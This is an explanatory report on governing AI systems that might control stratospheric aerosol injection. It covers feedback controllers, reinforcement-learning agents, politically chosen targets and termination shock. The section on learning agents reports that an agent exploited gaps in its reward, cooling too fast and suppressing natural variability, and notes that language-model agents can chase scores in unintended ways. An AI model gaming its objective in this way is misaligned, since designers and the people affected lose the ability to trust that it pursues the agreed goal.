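# Lessons from geoengineering governance for AI systems that control planetary processes

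## Solar geoengineering and what an AI would control

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. It leaves greenhouse gases in the air, so it only masks part of the warming they cause, and it does nothing directly about the carbon dioxide that is acidifying the oceans. No one has deployed it on a scale that would change the global temperature, so most of what researchers know about it comes from climate models, with some evidence from volcanic eruptions. No AI runs the climate today. But an SRM programme would need adjusting for decades, and people already use AI for some of the work it would involve, so it matters exactly what an AI in charge of one would control.

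### How aerosol injection would work

The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of incoming sunlight back into space. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by raising that share slightly. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 km up. The usual candidate is sulphur dioxide, which turns into fine sulphate particles over a month or so. Winds then spread the particles, which scatter sunlight. The main alternative, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean so that they form more and smaller droplets and reflect more light.

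Climate scientists compare influences on the climate by their radiative forcing, which is the change that something outside the climate system makes to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere since pre-industrial times exerts a forcing of about 2.3 watts per square metre, according to the Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025). An aerosol layer would exert a negative forcing, which would cool the planet.

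The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines is the benchmark for solar geoengineering. The Royal Society estimates that it put around 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and caused a peak cooling of around 0.3 °C, which lasted a few years. Other accounts commonly give about 20 million tonnes and 0.5 °C. The estimates differ less in cooling per million tonnes, which is about 0.02 °C in the first and 0.025 °C in the second.

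Pinatubo showed that sulphate in the stratosphere cools the planet, but it is a much weaker guide to injecting sulphate deliberately for forty years. An eruption is a single pulse, and the ways a long programme would differ from it have been studied only in models. Under steady injection the particles would grow larger, and large particles scatter light less efficiently and fall out sooner, so each extra tonne would produce less cooling. Simulations suggest that this becomes serious only above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year. Land also cools much faster than the ocean after an eruption, so a long programme would produce a different pattern of temperatures from the one seen in the years after Pinatubo. And an event that fades within a few years is little or no guide to how decades of aerosol would affect El Niño.

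The aerosol particles last one to two years in the stratosphere, while carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer. About 40 per cent of any amount released today is gone in 20 years and another 20 per cent within the century, but a fifth remains after 1,000 years. Offsetting the warming from carbon dioxide would therefore require replenishing the particles repeatedly. In the mildest scenario, countries cut emissions hard, remove carbon from the air and use aerosols only to reduce peak warming. Even then, the Royal Society expects deployment to last decades to centuries, and whoever began it would not know how long it would have to continue.

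Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take a large but plausible amount of material, roughly 10 million tonnes every year. Delivering it would require about 1,800 flights a day carrying 15 tonnes each, compared with about 650 daily take-offs at London Heathrow. Today's large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where it begins at a lower altitude, and particles released there fall out sooner.

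Carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the atmosphere and traps heat everywhere, whereas an aerosol layer is patchier and acts on sunlight. Aerosol cooling can therefore cancel warming in the global average and still leave regional differences. It would also reduce average global rainfall more than the same amount of cooling achieved by cutting greenhouse gases.

The effects depend a good deal on where aircraft release the particles. Particles released in one hemisphere mostly stay there unless the release is near the equator, and in models a programme confined to one hemisphere shifts the tropical rains. Injection at the equator alone reduces rainfall around the equator. Splitting the injections between about 30° north and 30° south cools the planet more evenly, and most of the encouraging results assume a similar arrangement, run with wide international agreement.

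Even with a sensible pattern, regional forecasts are uncertain. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions. West Africa is one example. Geoengineering News (2026), in its *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates*, summarised a preprint in which Kwesi Quagraine and colleagues simulated high-latitude injection with two models. In one, much of the land inland from the Guinea Coast became wetter. The other showed a weaker, mixed response, with some areas drier. Both showed longer droughts in the Sahel. A West African farmer would want to know which model the operator (whoever runs the injections from day to day) trusted.

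### Easy to start, hard to stop

Two features make solar geoengineering unusually difficult to govern. The first is that a single actor could begin it. Alia Hassan and Whitney Peterson of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering point out in *From Taboo to Assumed* (2026) that removing carbon dioxide from the air is a problem of collective action, because many countries must pay for decades and none can keep the benefit to itself. Aerosol injection poses the opposite problem because it is fast and relatively cheap, and a few governments could change rainfall and harvests in places that had no say. Economists use the term "free driver" for an actor that can impose its preferred amount of a cheap intervention on everyone else.

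The other feature is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the injections stopped and nobody resumed them. A running programme would mask some of the warming that greenhouse gases would otherwise have caused. Once the injections stopped, more than half of this masked warming would probably arrive within ten years. Operators could always ground the aircraft, but in *First Comes the Science*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) call this kind of reversibility a trap.

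Solar geoengineering is easy to start, which is a reason to want a strong means of stopping it, but stopping is dangerous and can itself do damage. This matters particularly for an AI, because the obvious response to a misbehaving program is to switch it off, and here that would be safe only if someone else kept the aircraft flying.

### Four roles for an AI

In 2009 the Royal Society used SRM to mean "solar radiation management". It now uses "modification" because "management" suggests a degree of control that present knowledge does not allow. The same caution applies to the phrase "AI control of the climate", which can mean at least four things: forecasting, advising, choosing injections within limits that people have set, and choosing the goal itself.

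AI is already widely used for forecasting. Anna Michalak, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, and John Platt, who leads applied science at Google Research, observe in *The Algorithmic Planet* (2026) that AI models now beat traditional physics-based ones at predicting the weather. They also explain why this success does not carry over to climate. A weather model can be checked against the actual weather every day, but a model of the climate in 2060 has only short records to learn from and one Earth to be tested on. The problem is even worse for aerosol injection, because nobody has observed a sustained programme. A model's accuracy in forecasting next week's storms is therefore poor evidence that it can predict how thirty years of sulphate injection would affect the monsoon.

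An AI in the advising role would compare possible programmes and recommend one, and people would decide. Early forms of this exist. Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) have proposed using deep learning, and techniques for explaining its outputs, to speed up the assessment of solar geoengineering, because conventional Earth system models need so much computing power. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, see growing interest in using AI to accelerate climate policy generally, and regard it as an urgent dilemma for democracies. An adviser has no formal power, but its influence in practice depends on whether anybody can check its work. If checking takes months on a supercomputer and the advice takes a minute, officials will probably check less than they intend to.

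The next role is the first in which the AI acts. People would set a target, perhaps a global temperature of 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, along with a ceiling on tonnage and a list of permitted sites. A controller, an algorithm that compares measurements with the target, would then decide how much to inject, where and when. So far, researchers have let control algorithms steer aerosol injections only in climate models.

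Similar AI systems are already in use outside climate intervention. Michalak and Platt describe AI that helps to balance electricity grids by charging batteries when wind and sun are plentiful and discharging them when demand peaks. The grid suits AI because sensors report actual supply and demand throughout the system, so errors show up at once. An aerosol controller would get much slower feedback. In climate models, only about half of the full temperature response to a sustained change arrives within ten years, and natural swings in the weather obscure even that. The controller would make several more adjustments before it had good evidence about the effect of the first.

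Whoever sets the goal for solar geoengineering decides how much warming to mask, for how long, and which regions' interests count when they conflict. No AI has this role. The Royal Society treats the extent and duration of any masking as a policy choice, and few people would dispute this in principle.

A controller meant only to choose injections can easily end up choosing the goal too, without anyone noticing. Suppose a government tells it only to hold the global average temperature at a certain level. Many combinations of injection sites and amounts would meet that target, but they would leave different countries with different rainfall. The controller has to pick one, and whatever rule it uses, even "use the least sulphur", becomes a goal that no one debated. There is some modelling evidence that a global target doesn't settle regional outcomes. In a preprint summarised by Geoengineering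 News (2026) in its *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates*, Cindy Wang, Daniele Visioni and colleagues found that injection can meet global temperature targets and still fail to restore regional and seasonal climates.

### What an analogy can establish

There is no AI-run geoengineering programme to examine, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, and such comparisons can mislead. The Alliance for Just Deliberation faced this problem in a 2026 series comparing solar geoengineering with gene editing, carbon removal and AI. In the introduction, *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) offer the comparisons as "orientation rather than prediction" and call the essays provocations.

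The gene-editing essay shows how such a comparison can be useful. CRISPR, which made gene editing cheap and precise, became practical in 2012. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists and ethicists had foreseen the danger, but it was only after his announcement that the World Health Organization convened its advisory groups and several countries reviewed or tightened their rules. Awareness of a risk is therefore not enough to stop a determined person, and this is plausibly true of aerosols too. The comparison is limited because a doctor can confine an edit to one patient, while a stratospheric aerosol layer crosses borders and must be maintained for decades.

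Gene drives, which spread a trait through a whole wild population, are a closer match. Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma (2024) had already paired them with aerosol injection in *Improving risk governance strategies via learning*, because both involve deep uncertainty and effects that travel through connected systems.

Carbon removal shows a different risk. Hassan and Peterson write that by the time political bodies formally took it up, modellers had already built it into the standard pathways to 1.5 °C, and the assumption had become entrenched. The modellers narrowed the choice simply by doing their job, without anyone seizing power, and an AI in the advising role could do the same. But carbon removal is slow and expensive, which left time to correct course.

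Cases like these can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, but not how often such failures occur. The series looked for lessons in technologies that had developed faster than the rules governing them, so its cases don't show how well governance usually keeps up. A remedy that worked in one field may also not work in another.

A subtler problem is that the analogy people choose for solar geoengineering largely shapes their conclusions before any evidence comes in. This came up in June 2026, when the Alliance brought together nearly twenty researchers and practitioners from AI, public health, energy and climate. In *Readiness Is Not a Destination*, her account of the meeting, Peterson (2026) recalls that American households bought duct tape and plastic sheeting after September 11 to prepare for a danger nobody had defined. One participant remarked that the field has not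 settled whether solar geoengineering is the pandemic or the vaccine. People who see it as the pandemic will look for precedents in containment, while those who see it as the vaccine will look for them in safe delivery, and both will find some.

Some of the evidence from solar geoengineering applies directly to an AI-run programme. Sulphate stays in the stratosphere for a year or two and masks the same amount of warming whether a ministry or an AI orders the flights. Evidence about how treaties, companies and protesters have acted is harder to apply, because those cases involve people who wanted revenue, feared an election or cared about their reputation. A lesson from them carries over only if it would still hold without those motives.

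## Computer controllers that steer simulated aerosol injection

For more than a decade, climate modellers have used algorithms to set how much to cool a simulated Earth. Most of these controllers are feedback rules like those engineers use in aircraft and heart pacemakers, not AI in the usual sense, and the core of one fits on a single line. They are still the closest thing anyone has built to an automated SRM programme, and because the rules are so simple, it is easy to see how much they depend on the measurements and on whoever chose the target.

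### How a controller sets the next injection

MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2013) point out in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system* that feedback routinely controls systems that engineers only partly understand. They still accept that limited understanding of the climate, which people often raise as an objection to SRM, is a reason for caution. An operator who can measure the result and adjust the amount of aerosol needs only a rough climate model, whereas working out the right amount in advance would require an accurate one. If the aerosol turned out to be twice as effective as expected, a fixed schedule would cool the planet twice as much as intended, but a controller with moderate settings would still bring the temperature to its target, though at a different speed.

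Each year the controller takes the average temperature, subtracts the target to get the error, and sets the next year's injection from it. The standard rule is proportional-integral control:

next year's aerosol = kp × (this year's error) + ki × (sum of all yearly errors so far)

The first term, the proportional one, responds to the current error, which is the difference between the temperature and its target. It can't eliminate the error alone, because it supplies aerosol only while there is an error. The second term, the integral, keeps a running total of the error, so even a small persistent error increases the injection until the error is gone. The constants kp and ki, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts.

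*First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to control sulphur dioxide injections in a detailed climate model. The simulations covered 2020 to 2099 with very high emissions, which would otherwise have warmed the planet by nearly 5 °C. Once a year, the controller adjusted the amounts injected at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N. The modellers gave it three targets, rather than just a global average, because earlier simulations of tropical injection had tended to cool the north more than the south and leave the poles too warm.

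| Target | What it measures | Value to hold (2020 level) | Typical miss over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Global average surface temperature | 288.13 K (about 15 °C) | 0.19 °C |
| T1 | How much warmer the north is than the south | 0.76 K | 0.06 °C |
| T2 | How the poles compare with the equator | −5.98 K | 0.04 °C |

T1 and T2 are averages that weight each latitude differently. The weight for T1 is sin(latitude), which is positive in the north and negative in the south. The weight for T2 is (3 sin²(latitude) − 1)/2, which is negative near the equator and positive towards the poles.

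The controller started from an advance estimate, known as feedforward. Without aerosol the model warmed by about 0.06 °C a year. One unit of aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much the layer dims sunlight, cooled it by about 5.3 °C, so the modellers expected to need 0.011 more units every year. The feedback rule then corrected this estimate. For global temperature both gains were 0.028:

correction to optical depth = 0.028 × (this year's error in T0) + 0.028 × (sum of errors in T0)

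Similar rules handled T1 and T2, and a last step converted the results into tonnes at each site.

The advance estimate was badly wrong for the Southern Hemisphere. The modellers had calibrated it on ten-year runs, which are too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so it specified ever larger injections at 15°S. With feedback, the controller ended up injecting very little there. This is good evidence that feedback can correct designers' mistakes, at least in a model.

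The controller held all three targets, but by 2099 it was injecting 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, more than three times what the Royal Society estimates Pinatubo released. Kravitz and colleagues doubt that their model represents the climate accurately at such amounts. Meeting the targets also did not restore the climate of 2020. The targets were annual averages, and at high latitudes aerosols cool only while the sun is up, so the controller overcooled the summers to offset winters that stayed too warm. September Arctic sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent, and global rainfall fell below its 2020 level.

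The team tested the controller in one run, using the same model they had used to design it. An earlier controller that simply dimmed the simulated sun had also worked in a second model, but aerosols, which clump and drift, are much harder to simulate. Injection simulations are also often short compared with climatic timescales, which makes the slowest effects hard to assess, as Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026) note in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*.

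### A thermometer that reads too warm

In these simulations, the controller receives the model's exact temperature, but a real operator would rely on instruments. Random instrument errors would largely average out in a yearly global mean. A constant error would not, and the integral term would keep adjusting the injection until the measured temperature matched the target, leaving the actual temperature off by the full error.

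Suppose the true global temperature is exactly on target, but the instruments read 0.1 °C too warm. The controller registers an error of 0.1 °C. With the gains above, it adds 0.0028 of optical depth for the present error and another 0.0028 for the accumulated error, enough to cool the planet eventually by about 0.03 °C. The next reading is still above the target, so the running total grows and the controller adds more. It stops adding only when the reading matches the target:

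reading = true temperature + 0.1 °C = target

true temperature = target − 0.1 °C

The planet is now 0.1 °C colder than the agreed temperature. At the rate of cooling per tonne in the 2017 simulation, the programme is injecting about a million tonnes more sulphur dioxide a year than it needs. Yet its own records show an error of zero year after year. A controller with only the proportional term would have overcooled the planet much less, because it corrects only part of any error it measures.

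Feedback therefore protects an operator against errors in the climate model but not against errors in the temperature measurements. The same arithmetic applies to a bias larger than a tenth of a degree, or to a bias in T1, the temperature difference between the hemispheres. If the instruments mismeasured that difference, the controller could push the tropical rains north or south while reporting that the hemispheres were in balance. Better software would not help, because it would have no other evidence. Revealing the error would require measurements from someone independent of the operator.

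### El Niño, eruptions and the cost of delay

A controller that measures only temperature can't distinguish between the possible causes of a warm year. The cause may be greenhouse gases or El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises the global average, and the controller responds to both.

Diao, Barnes and Hurrell (2023), in *Influence of ENSO on stratospheric sulfur dioxide injection*, analysed ten runs of a later set of simulations called ARISE-SAI, in which a similar controller starts in 2035 and holds warming near 1.5 °C under moderate emissions. They attribute more than 70 per cent of the year-to-year variation in injections to El Niño and its cool counterpart La Niña. El Niño clearly affects the injections, but that figure, which comes from comparing two maps of temperature patterns, is probably too high. The direct correlation between their El Niño index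 and the yearly change in injection is only about 0.53, which would explain a little over a quarter of the variation.

The controller can make temperatures vary more because its corrections come a year late. After a warm El Niño year, it schedules extra sulphur for the following year. If La Niña has arrived by then, the extra aerosol adds to a natural cooling. Diao and colleagues tested this in a much simpler statistical model with an artificial, perfectly regular El Niño. When the cycle lasted two years, the controller increased the variance of global temperature by 34 per cent. This is an extreme case, since real cycles last between two and seven years, and at seven years the increase was small. Temperatures also varied more with injection than without it in the full climate simulations, but ten runs were too few to show that the controller was responsible.

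Some of this is unavoidable, because a controller that damps slow variations must amplify faster ones, which control engineers call the waterbed effect. Delay makes the problem worse, and MacMartin and colleagues compare it to an unfamiliar shower, where an impatient person keeps turning the knob before the water has responded to the last turn. Their 2013 analysis considered controllers that could amplify natural variations by at most 20 per cent at any frequency. A controller that acted every year on the past year's average could remove about two thirds of an error in 3.4 years, while one that acted every two years on a two-year average needed 6.3 years.

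This is a serious argument for automation. If a council of governments had to approve every adjustment, its deliberations would add delay, and the result would be either slower corrections or a less steady climate. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) would tighten the schedule further. It calls for operators to measure and adjust the radiative forcing itself on a timescale of about a month, roughly the time that particles take to mix over 1,000 km from north to south. A monthly check makes physical sense because forcing responds much sooner than temperature does.

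Adjusting injection every month in response to temperature is more doubtful. In the simple model of Diao and colleagues, monthly adjustment cut the variance of global temperature by about 30 per cent because the controller partly suppressed El Niño, and nobody knows how that would affect regional weather.

The controller's response to a natural fluctuation also depends on when the fluctuation occurs. Connolly, Prewett and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control Algorithm*, disconnected the ARISE-SAI controller from its climate model and fed it one temperature map at a time. With the warming expected in 2035, it injected 0.43 million tonnes a year. Adding an El Niño and a particular pattern of North Atlantic weather raised this by 65 per cent, to 0.71 million. The same patterns in 2045, when there was more warming to offset, raised the injection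 by only 8 per cent. A Pinatubo-sized eruption cut the injection to zero in 2035 and by about 40 per cent in 2045. Because the controller received only single maps, it had no accumulated errors to work from. These numbers therefore measure its sensitivity and do not forecast what a running programme would inject.

Few people would object to injecting less aerosol after a volcanic eruption has provided some of the cooling. Connolly and colleagues ask whether it is equally acceptable to inject more during El Niño than during La Niña. An operator could try to respond only to human-caused warming, but scientists can't yet reliably separate it from natural variation in real time, and a poor attempt would add its own errors. The choice of controller gains, which seems like a matter for engineers, therefore partly determines how much natural variation people will live with.

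### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, programmers specify a numerical reward instead of writing the rule. A program, usually called an agent, then uses trial and error to find a rule that earns as much reward as possible.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed using deep reinforcement learning to control aerosol injection. Each simulated year, their agent would choose one of ten injection levels for each of 73 latitude bands, which gives 10⁷³ possible combinations per year. Their chosen climate model took about 15 hours to simulate one year, so they planned to train a neural network that would imitate it in milliseconds. They described a design but reported no trained agent. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a broad survey, also suggested using reinforcement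 learning to decide where and when to release aerosols.

In December 2025 Quan, Koll and colleagues, in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, reported an agent that they had actually trained, in an idealised global climate model. Every month it received a map of how far surface temperature, and precipitation minus evaporation, had departed from the present-day climate, averaged over the previous five years. It then set the aerosol concentration at seven latitudes. Its reward each month was:

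reward = −√[(temperature deviation ÷ D₁)² + (water deviation ÷ D₂)²]

Here D₁ and D₂ are the deviations that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without aerosol, and "water" means precipitation minus evaporation. The score is zero for a perfect month and negative for any other.

In the main test, carbon dioxide doubled abruptly and the agent had to hold the climate steady for 30 years. Its total score was about −400 at first, when it acted at random, and −99 after 34 practice runs. The best constant, uniform aerosol layer that the team tried scored −124. Natural variability alone would have produced a score close to the agent's, so the agent had little room to improve further. The agent also did better on temperature and water at the same time, which earlier work with the same model had not achieved.

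But a constant layer is a weak baseline. Quan and colleagues did not compare their agent with the proportional-integral controllers that modellers already use, and they say this still needs to be done. There is no evidence yet that learned control of aerosols works better than these simpler controllers. The hope is that it will handle many targets at once. Quan and colleagues report that no linear controller has yet handled more than three.

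In two other tests, aerosol injection began only after the planet had warmed, and the agent used a different strategy. When its task was to restore the whole climate, it started with about 50 per cent more aerosol than it would eventually need, then cut back over ten years. This is the quickest way to cool an ocean that retains heat, and other researchers had reached the same conclusion by different methods. It would also be a reckless way to start a real programme, because it leaves no time to test the technology at small scale. The reward counted only deviations from the target climate, so it did not penalise the agent for starting too quickly.

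The team did anticipate that an agent could score better by suppressing natural variability as well as human-caused warming, so they based the reward on five-year averages. This mostly worked, although in the main test the agent still suppressed natural variability slightly. Language-model agents can also pursue a score in ways their designers did not intend.

The model leaves out much of what makes real injection difficult. Its ocean is a simple slab without the deep, slow circulation that made the advance estimate inaccurate in 2017. Its aerosol stays wherever the agent puts it, at a fixed particle size, whereas a real operator would control only the injections, and winds would then spread the aerosol. The agent was also trained on the same sudden doubling of carbon dioxide every time, so its results cannot show how it would handle scenarios outside its training.

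The trained network also needed about a thousand simulated years of training. It would have to be trained before it was used on the real Earth, so it would carry over the errors of its climate model. A proportional-integral controller has the same problem, but its integral term removes any persistent deviation from the target that the instruments can measure, as long as the system stays stable. The network has no integral term to guarantee this, and it is much harder to inspect than a pair of gains.

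### Why the target is a political choice

Governments usually state their climate aims in words, but a controller needs them as a formula. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) presents this translation as a technical improvement. It is one, but whoever writes the formula also has to settle questions that the words left open. Kravitz and colleagues picked three objectives to run their experiment, but they called choosing the objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

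*Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance* (MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues, 2019) explains why targets are simpler to choose for emissions cuts than for aerosol injection. Lower emissions mean less climate damage, so a single number such as 2 °C can stand in for many different harms. With aerosols, the same global temperature can come with different regional outcomes. Adding more targets might make negotiations easier, because each party could get some of what it wants. But the climate is one connected system, and no controller could set temperature and rainfall separately in each country.

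With the reward that Quan and colleagues used, an agent's choice between programmes can depend on the weights given to temperature and water. In an invented example, programme A leaves 20 per cent of the warming and 60 per cent of the change in water uncorrected, while programme B leaves 50 per cent of the warming and 30 per cent of the change in water. With equal weights, A scores −0.63 and B scores −0.58, so the agent would choose B. If temperature counts double and the aerosol science stays the same, A scores −0.72 and B scores −1.04, so the agent would choose A. People in cities with dangerous heat would gain from this switch, and farmers who depend on rain would lose.

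How the formula combines places matters just as much, and there are several defensible ways to do it. This reward averages conditions around each circle of latitude before measuring the deviation, so extra rain in southern India could cancel out a drought in the Sahel, and the agent would not be penalised. It also weights by area, so a square kilometre of empty ocean counts as much as one in Lagos. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested scoring the programme by the worst-hit place, with separate weights for rainfall and temperature. That would protect minorities, but a single thinly populated spot could then determine injections for everyone. They also mention weighting by population, which would favour India over Tuvalu, and by how well a place can cope, which could favour poor countries over rich ones.

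Designers also have to choose a baseline. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold measured change from the pre-industrial climate, Quan and colleagues from roughly today's, and Kravitz and colleagues from that of 2020. A country that has already lost rainfall to warming would want the pre-industrial baseline, while one that has gained a longer growing season might prefer a more recent one. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) suggests a penalty on the size of the intervention, but even that involves weighing the risks of sulphur against the risks of heat.

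MacMartin and colleagues separate strategic decisions, such as what the programme is for, from operational ones, such as how to adjust it in response to measurements. They expect strategic decisions to be mainly political and operational ones mainly technical, though each involves some of both. Operational adjustments need to be frequent, but it may take decades to establish that the aerosols, and not natural variability, changed the rainfall in a particular region. After a bad drought, a government would want to change the target immediately, long before anyone could show that the programme had caused the drought. MacMartin and colleagues therefore suggest making technical adjustments quickly and deliberately slowing decisions about goals.

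Software alone would not separate choosing the goal from operating the controller. In ARISE-SAI, the global temperature target is a single number, 288.64 K, and anyone able to edit it could cool or warm the whole simulated planet without changing the algorithm. Changing a trained agent's goal requires writing a new reward and training again, which Quan and colleagues estimate might take two months on 2,000 processors in a state-of-the-art model. Someone would then have to check that the new agent pursued the new goal.

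The political body that authorises an AI-run programme should set its targets, weights and baseline in public, and neither the AI nor the operator should be able to change them. The AI could adjust injections monthly or yearly within those limits. Changing the goal should require a slower decision by the same body, based on measurements that the operator does not control.

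## Sudden stops in climate and economic models

An aerosol programme cools the planet only while the aircraft keep flying, whoever sets its target. Carbon dioxide outlasts the particles by centuries, so ending the flights would bring back the warming the particles had masked. Nobody has observed a programme stop, so the evidence on termination shock comes from climate models in which researchers switched the cooling off and economic models in which they assumed how often that might happen. The climate models give broadly similar results, with fast warming after a stop. Researchers disagree much more about how likely a lasting stop is and whether that danger outweighs the benefit of the cooling.

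### How fast the warming would return

The size of the shock depends on how much warming the programme was masking. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, estimate this with a formula that links warming since pre-industrial times, T, to the concentration of carbon dioxide, S, in parts per million (ppm):

T = 2.3 × log₂(S ÷ 280)

The formula starts from the pre-industrial CO2 concentration of 280 ppm and adds 2.3 °C of warming for every doubling. The 2.3 °C figure was chosen so that today's 427 ppm gives today's warming of 1.4 °C. At 560 ppm, double the pre-industrial level, the formula gives 2.3 °C, so a programme that held warming to 1.5 °C would be masking 0.8 °C.

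If the flights stopped, the 0.8 °C would return gradually, because the aerosol layer thins slowly and the oceans take time to warm. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, use measurements taken after volcanic eruptions to estimate how the layer would decay:

share of aerosol left after t years = e^(−t)

About 98 per cent of the aerosol would remain a week after injection stopped and 92 per cent after a month. Half would be gone after just over eight months. Temperature responds more slowly. When modellers change the forcing suddenly, about a quarter of the eventual warming or cooling occurs within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. In the example, roughly 0.4 °C of warming would return in the first decade, in addition to any warming from new emissions.

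A short interruption would therefore do little harm. SRM360's explainer *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a large programme stopped for one year, lost about 20 per cent of its cooling and soon recovered. By the formula above, more than 60 per cent of the aerosol would have gone by the end of that year, so the oceans provide much of the protection. Marine cloud brightening would leave less time, because its effect on clouds disappears within days, though the planet would still take weeks to warm substantially.

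*Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the masked warming returned faster after a permanent stop, within five to eight years. The estimates probably differ partly because they define the return of warming differently. Parker and Irvine measure progress towards the temperature the planet would reach after centuries. The shorter estimate seems to be the time the planet takes to reach the temperature it would have had without geoengineering, while its oceans were still warming.

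### Experiments that ended the cooling for good

In 2007, Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira simulated the failure of geoengineering in a model that included the carbon cycle. Estrada and colleagues put the resulting warming at 10 to 20 times the twentieth-century rate. They also cite a later estimate of 0.13 to 0.76 °C a year. Even the low end, 1.3 °C a decade, is more than twice the peak rate of about 0.5 °C a decade in the highest standard emissions scenario.

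The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) had many modelling groups run the same test, called G2. Carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year, and the modellers dim the simulated sun just enough to keep the planet from warming. After 50 years they restore the sunlight all at once and keep the model running. By then carbon dioxide is 64 per cent above its starting level, so by Hartzmark and Shue's formula the dimming is masking about 1.7 °C, twice as much as in the example above. The shock in G2 is also slightly too abrupt, because real aerosols would take months to thin out.

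Speed matters most for living things that cannot move quickly. Ecologists estimate how fast a species would have to travel to stay at the temperature it is used to:

speed needed = warming per year ÷ change in temperature per kilometre

In 2018 Christopher Trisos and colleagues estimated how fast species would have to move to stay in their preferred climate if aerosol injection ended abruptly. SRM360 reports that species would have to move almost three times as fast, on average, as under moderate warming. If it gets 1 °C cooler for every 150 km towards the pole, for example, warming of 0.02 °C a year moves a species' preferred climate 3 km a year, and warming three times as fast moves it 9 km. A forest that spreads by dropping seeds would have little chance of keeping up. The result is an average for one scenario, and it measures how fast suitable conditions would move, not how many species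 would die out.

### The argument that someone would restart the flights

All of these experiments make the stop sudden and permanent, because a large, abrupt change produces the clearest signal. Parker and Irvine object that this is also the worst case, and that judging the risk requires considering how likely it is as well as how much damage it would do. They argue that a termination shock would happen only if the programme were masking a lot of warming and the injections ended suddenly and stayed off for many months.

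A small programme could safely stop all at once. If people will accept at most 0.2 °C of extra warming in a decade, and half of the masked warming returns in that time, such a programme can mask up to 0.4 °C. The 0.8 °C programme masks twice that much, so it would need to wind down slowly. Parker and Irvine suggest allowing 50 years for each degree of masked warming, which keeps the added warming to 0.2 °C a decade, the peak rate in a scenario with deep emissions cuts. The 0.8 °C programme would then take 40 years to wind down. Winding it down in 16 years would add warming at 0.5 °C a decade, which most researchers consider dangerously fast.

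If a large programme stopped suddenly, somebody would still have several months to resume the injections before temperatures rose much. Parker and Irvine ask what could keep everyone from doing so. They distinguish forced stops, in which people want to continue but can't, from elective ones, in which somebody decides to end the cooling.

Forcing a cooling programme to stop would be difficult. Cooling by more than 1 watt per square metre would take hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so terrorists would struggle to destroy enough of them. Spare aircraft from anywhere in the world could replace the losses. Money is also unlikely to run out. Parker and Irvine assume a first-year cost of $50 billion, which is above the highest estimates they knew of. The combined output of the 20 largest economies would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before $50 billion equalled 1 per cent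 of it. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21 per cent. Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. That exception is more serious for a programme run by an AI than for one people run by hand.

For an elective stop to happen, determined opponents would have to take power at home, prefer a sudden stop to a gradual one, and then prevent every other capable country from taking over. Parker and Irvine compare them to people who fought against a nuclear power station near their homes. Once it is running, hardly any of them would want to close it by causing a meltdown. If several countries can resume the injections, none of them can end the cooling alone. This protects the world from termination shock, but Parker and Irvine acknowledge that it might also leave a poor region that suffered badly from the aerosols with no way to stop them.

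### Disasters that would also disable the backups

The estimate of a months-long buffer rests on fairly well-understood physics, but how people would use that time is much less certain. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon points out in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that governments have failed to take climate measures they could easily afford, so even if a restart would be cheap, it doesn't follow that anyone would pay for it.

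She also doubts that spreading a programme around the world makes it safer. If one country makes the aircraft, another the nozzles and a third the sulphur compounds, a disaster in any of them could stop the whole programme. Spare fleets create another danger, because the owner of one could gain control of the global temperature by sabotaging the fleet in use. The sabotage scenario is speculative, but the concern about components is practical, because spreading out the airfields doesn't help if they all depend on one factory.

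*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) focuses on disasters that would hit the main programme and its backups together. A solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 could cut electricity for months and possibly years, damage satellites and ground high-altitude aircraft. The disruption could therefore outlast the buffer before temperatures rebound. Estimates of the chance of a large storm within roughly a decade range from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent, so the risk is very uncertain. After a nuclear war, survivors would face sudden cooling, then the return of the warming that the aerosols had masked, and restarting aerosol flights would be a low priority.

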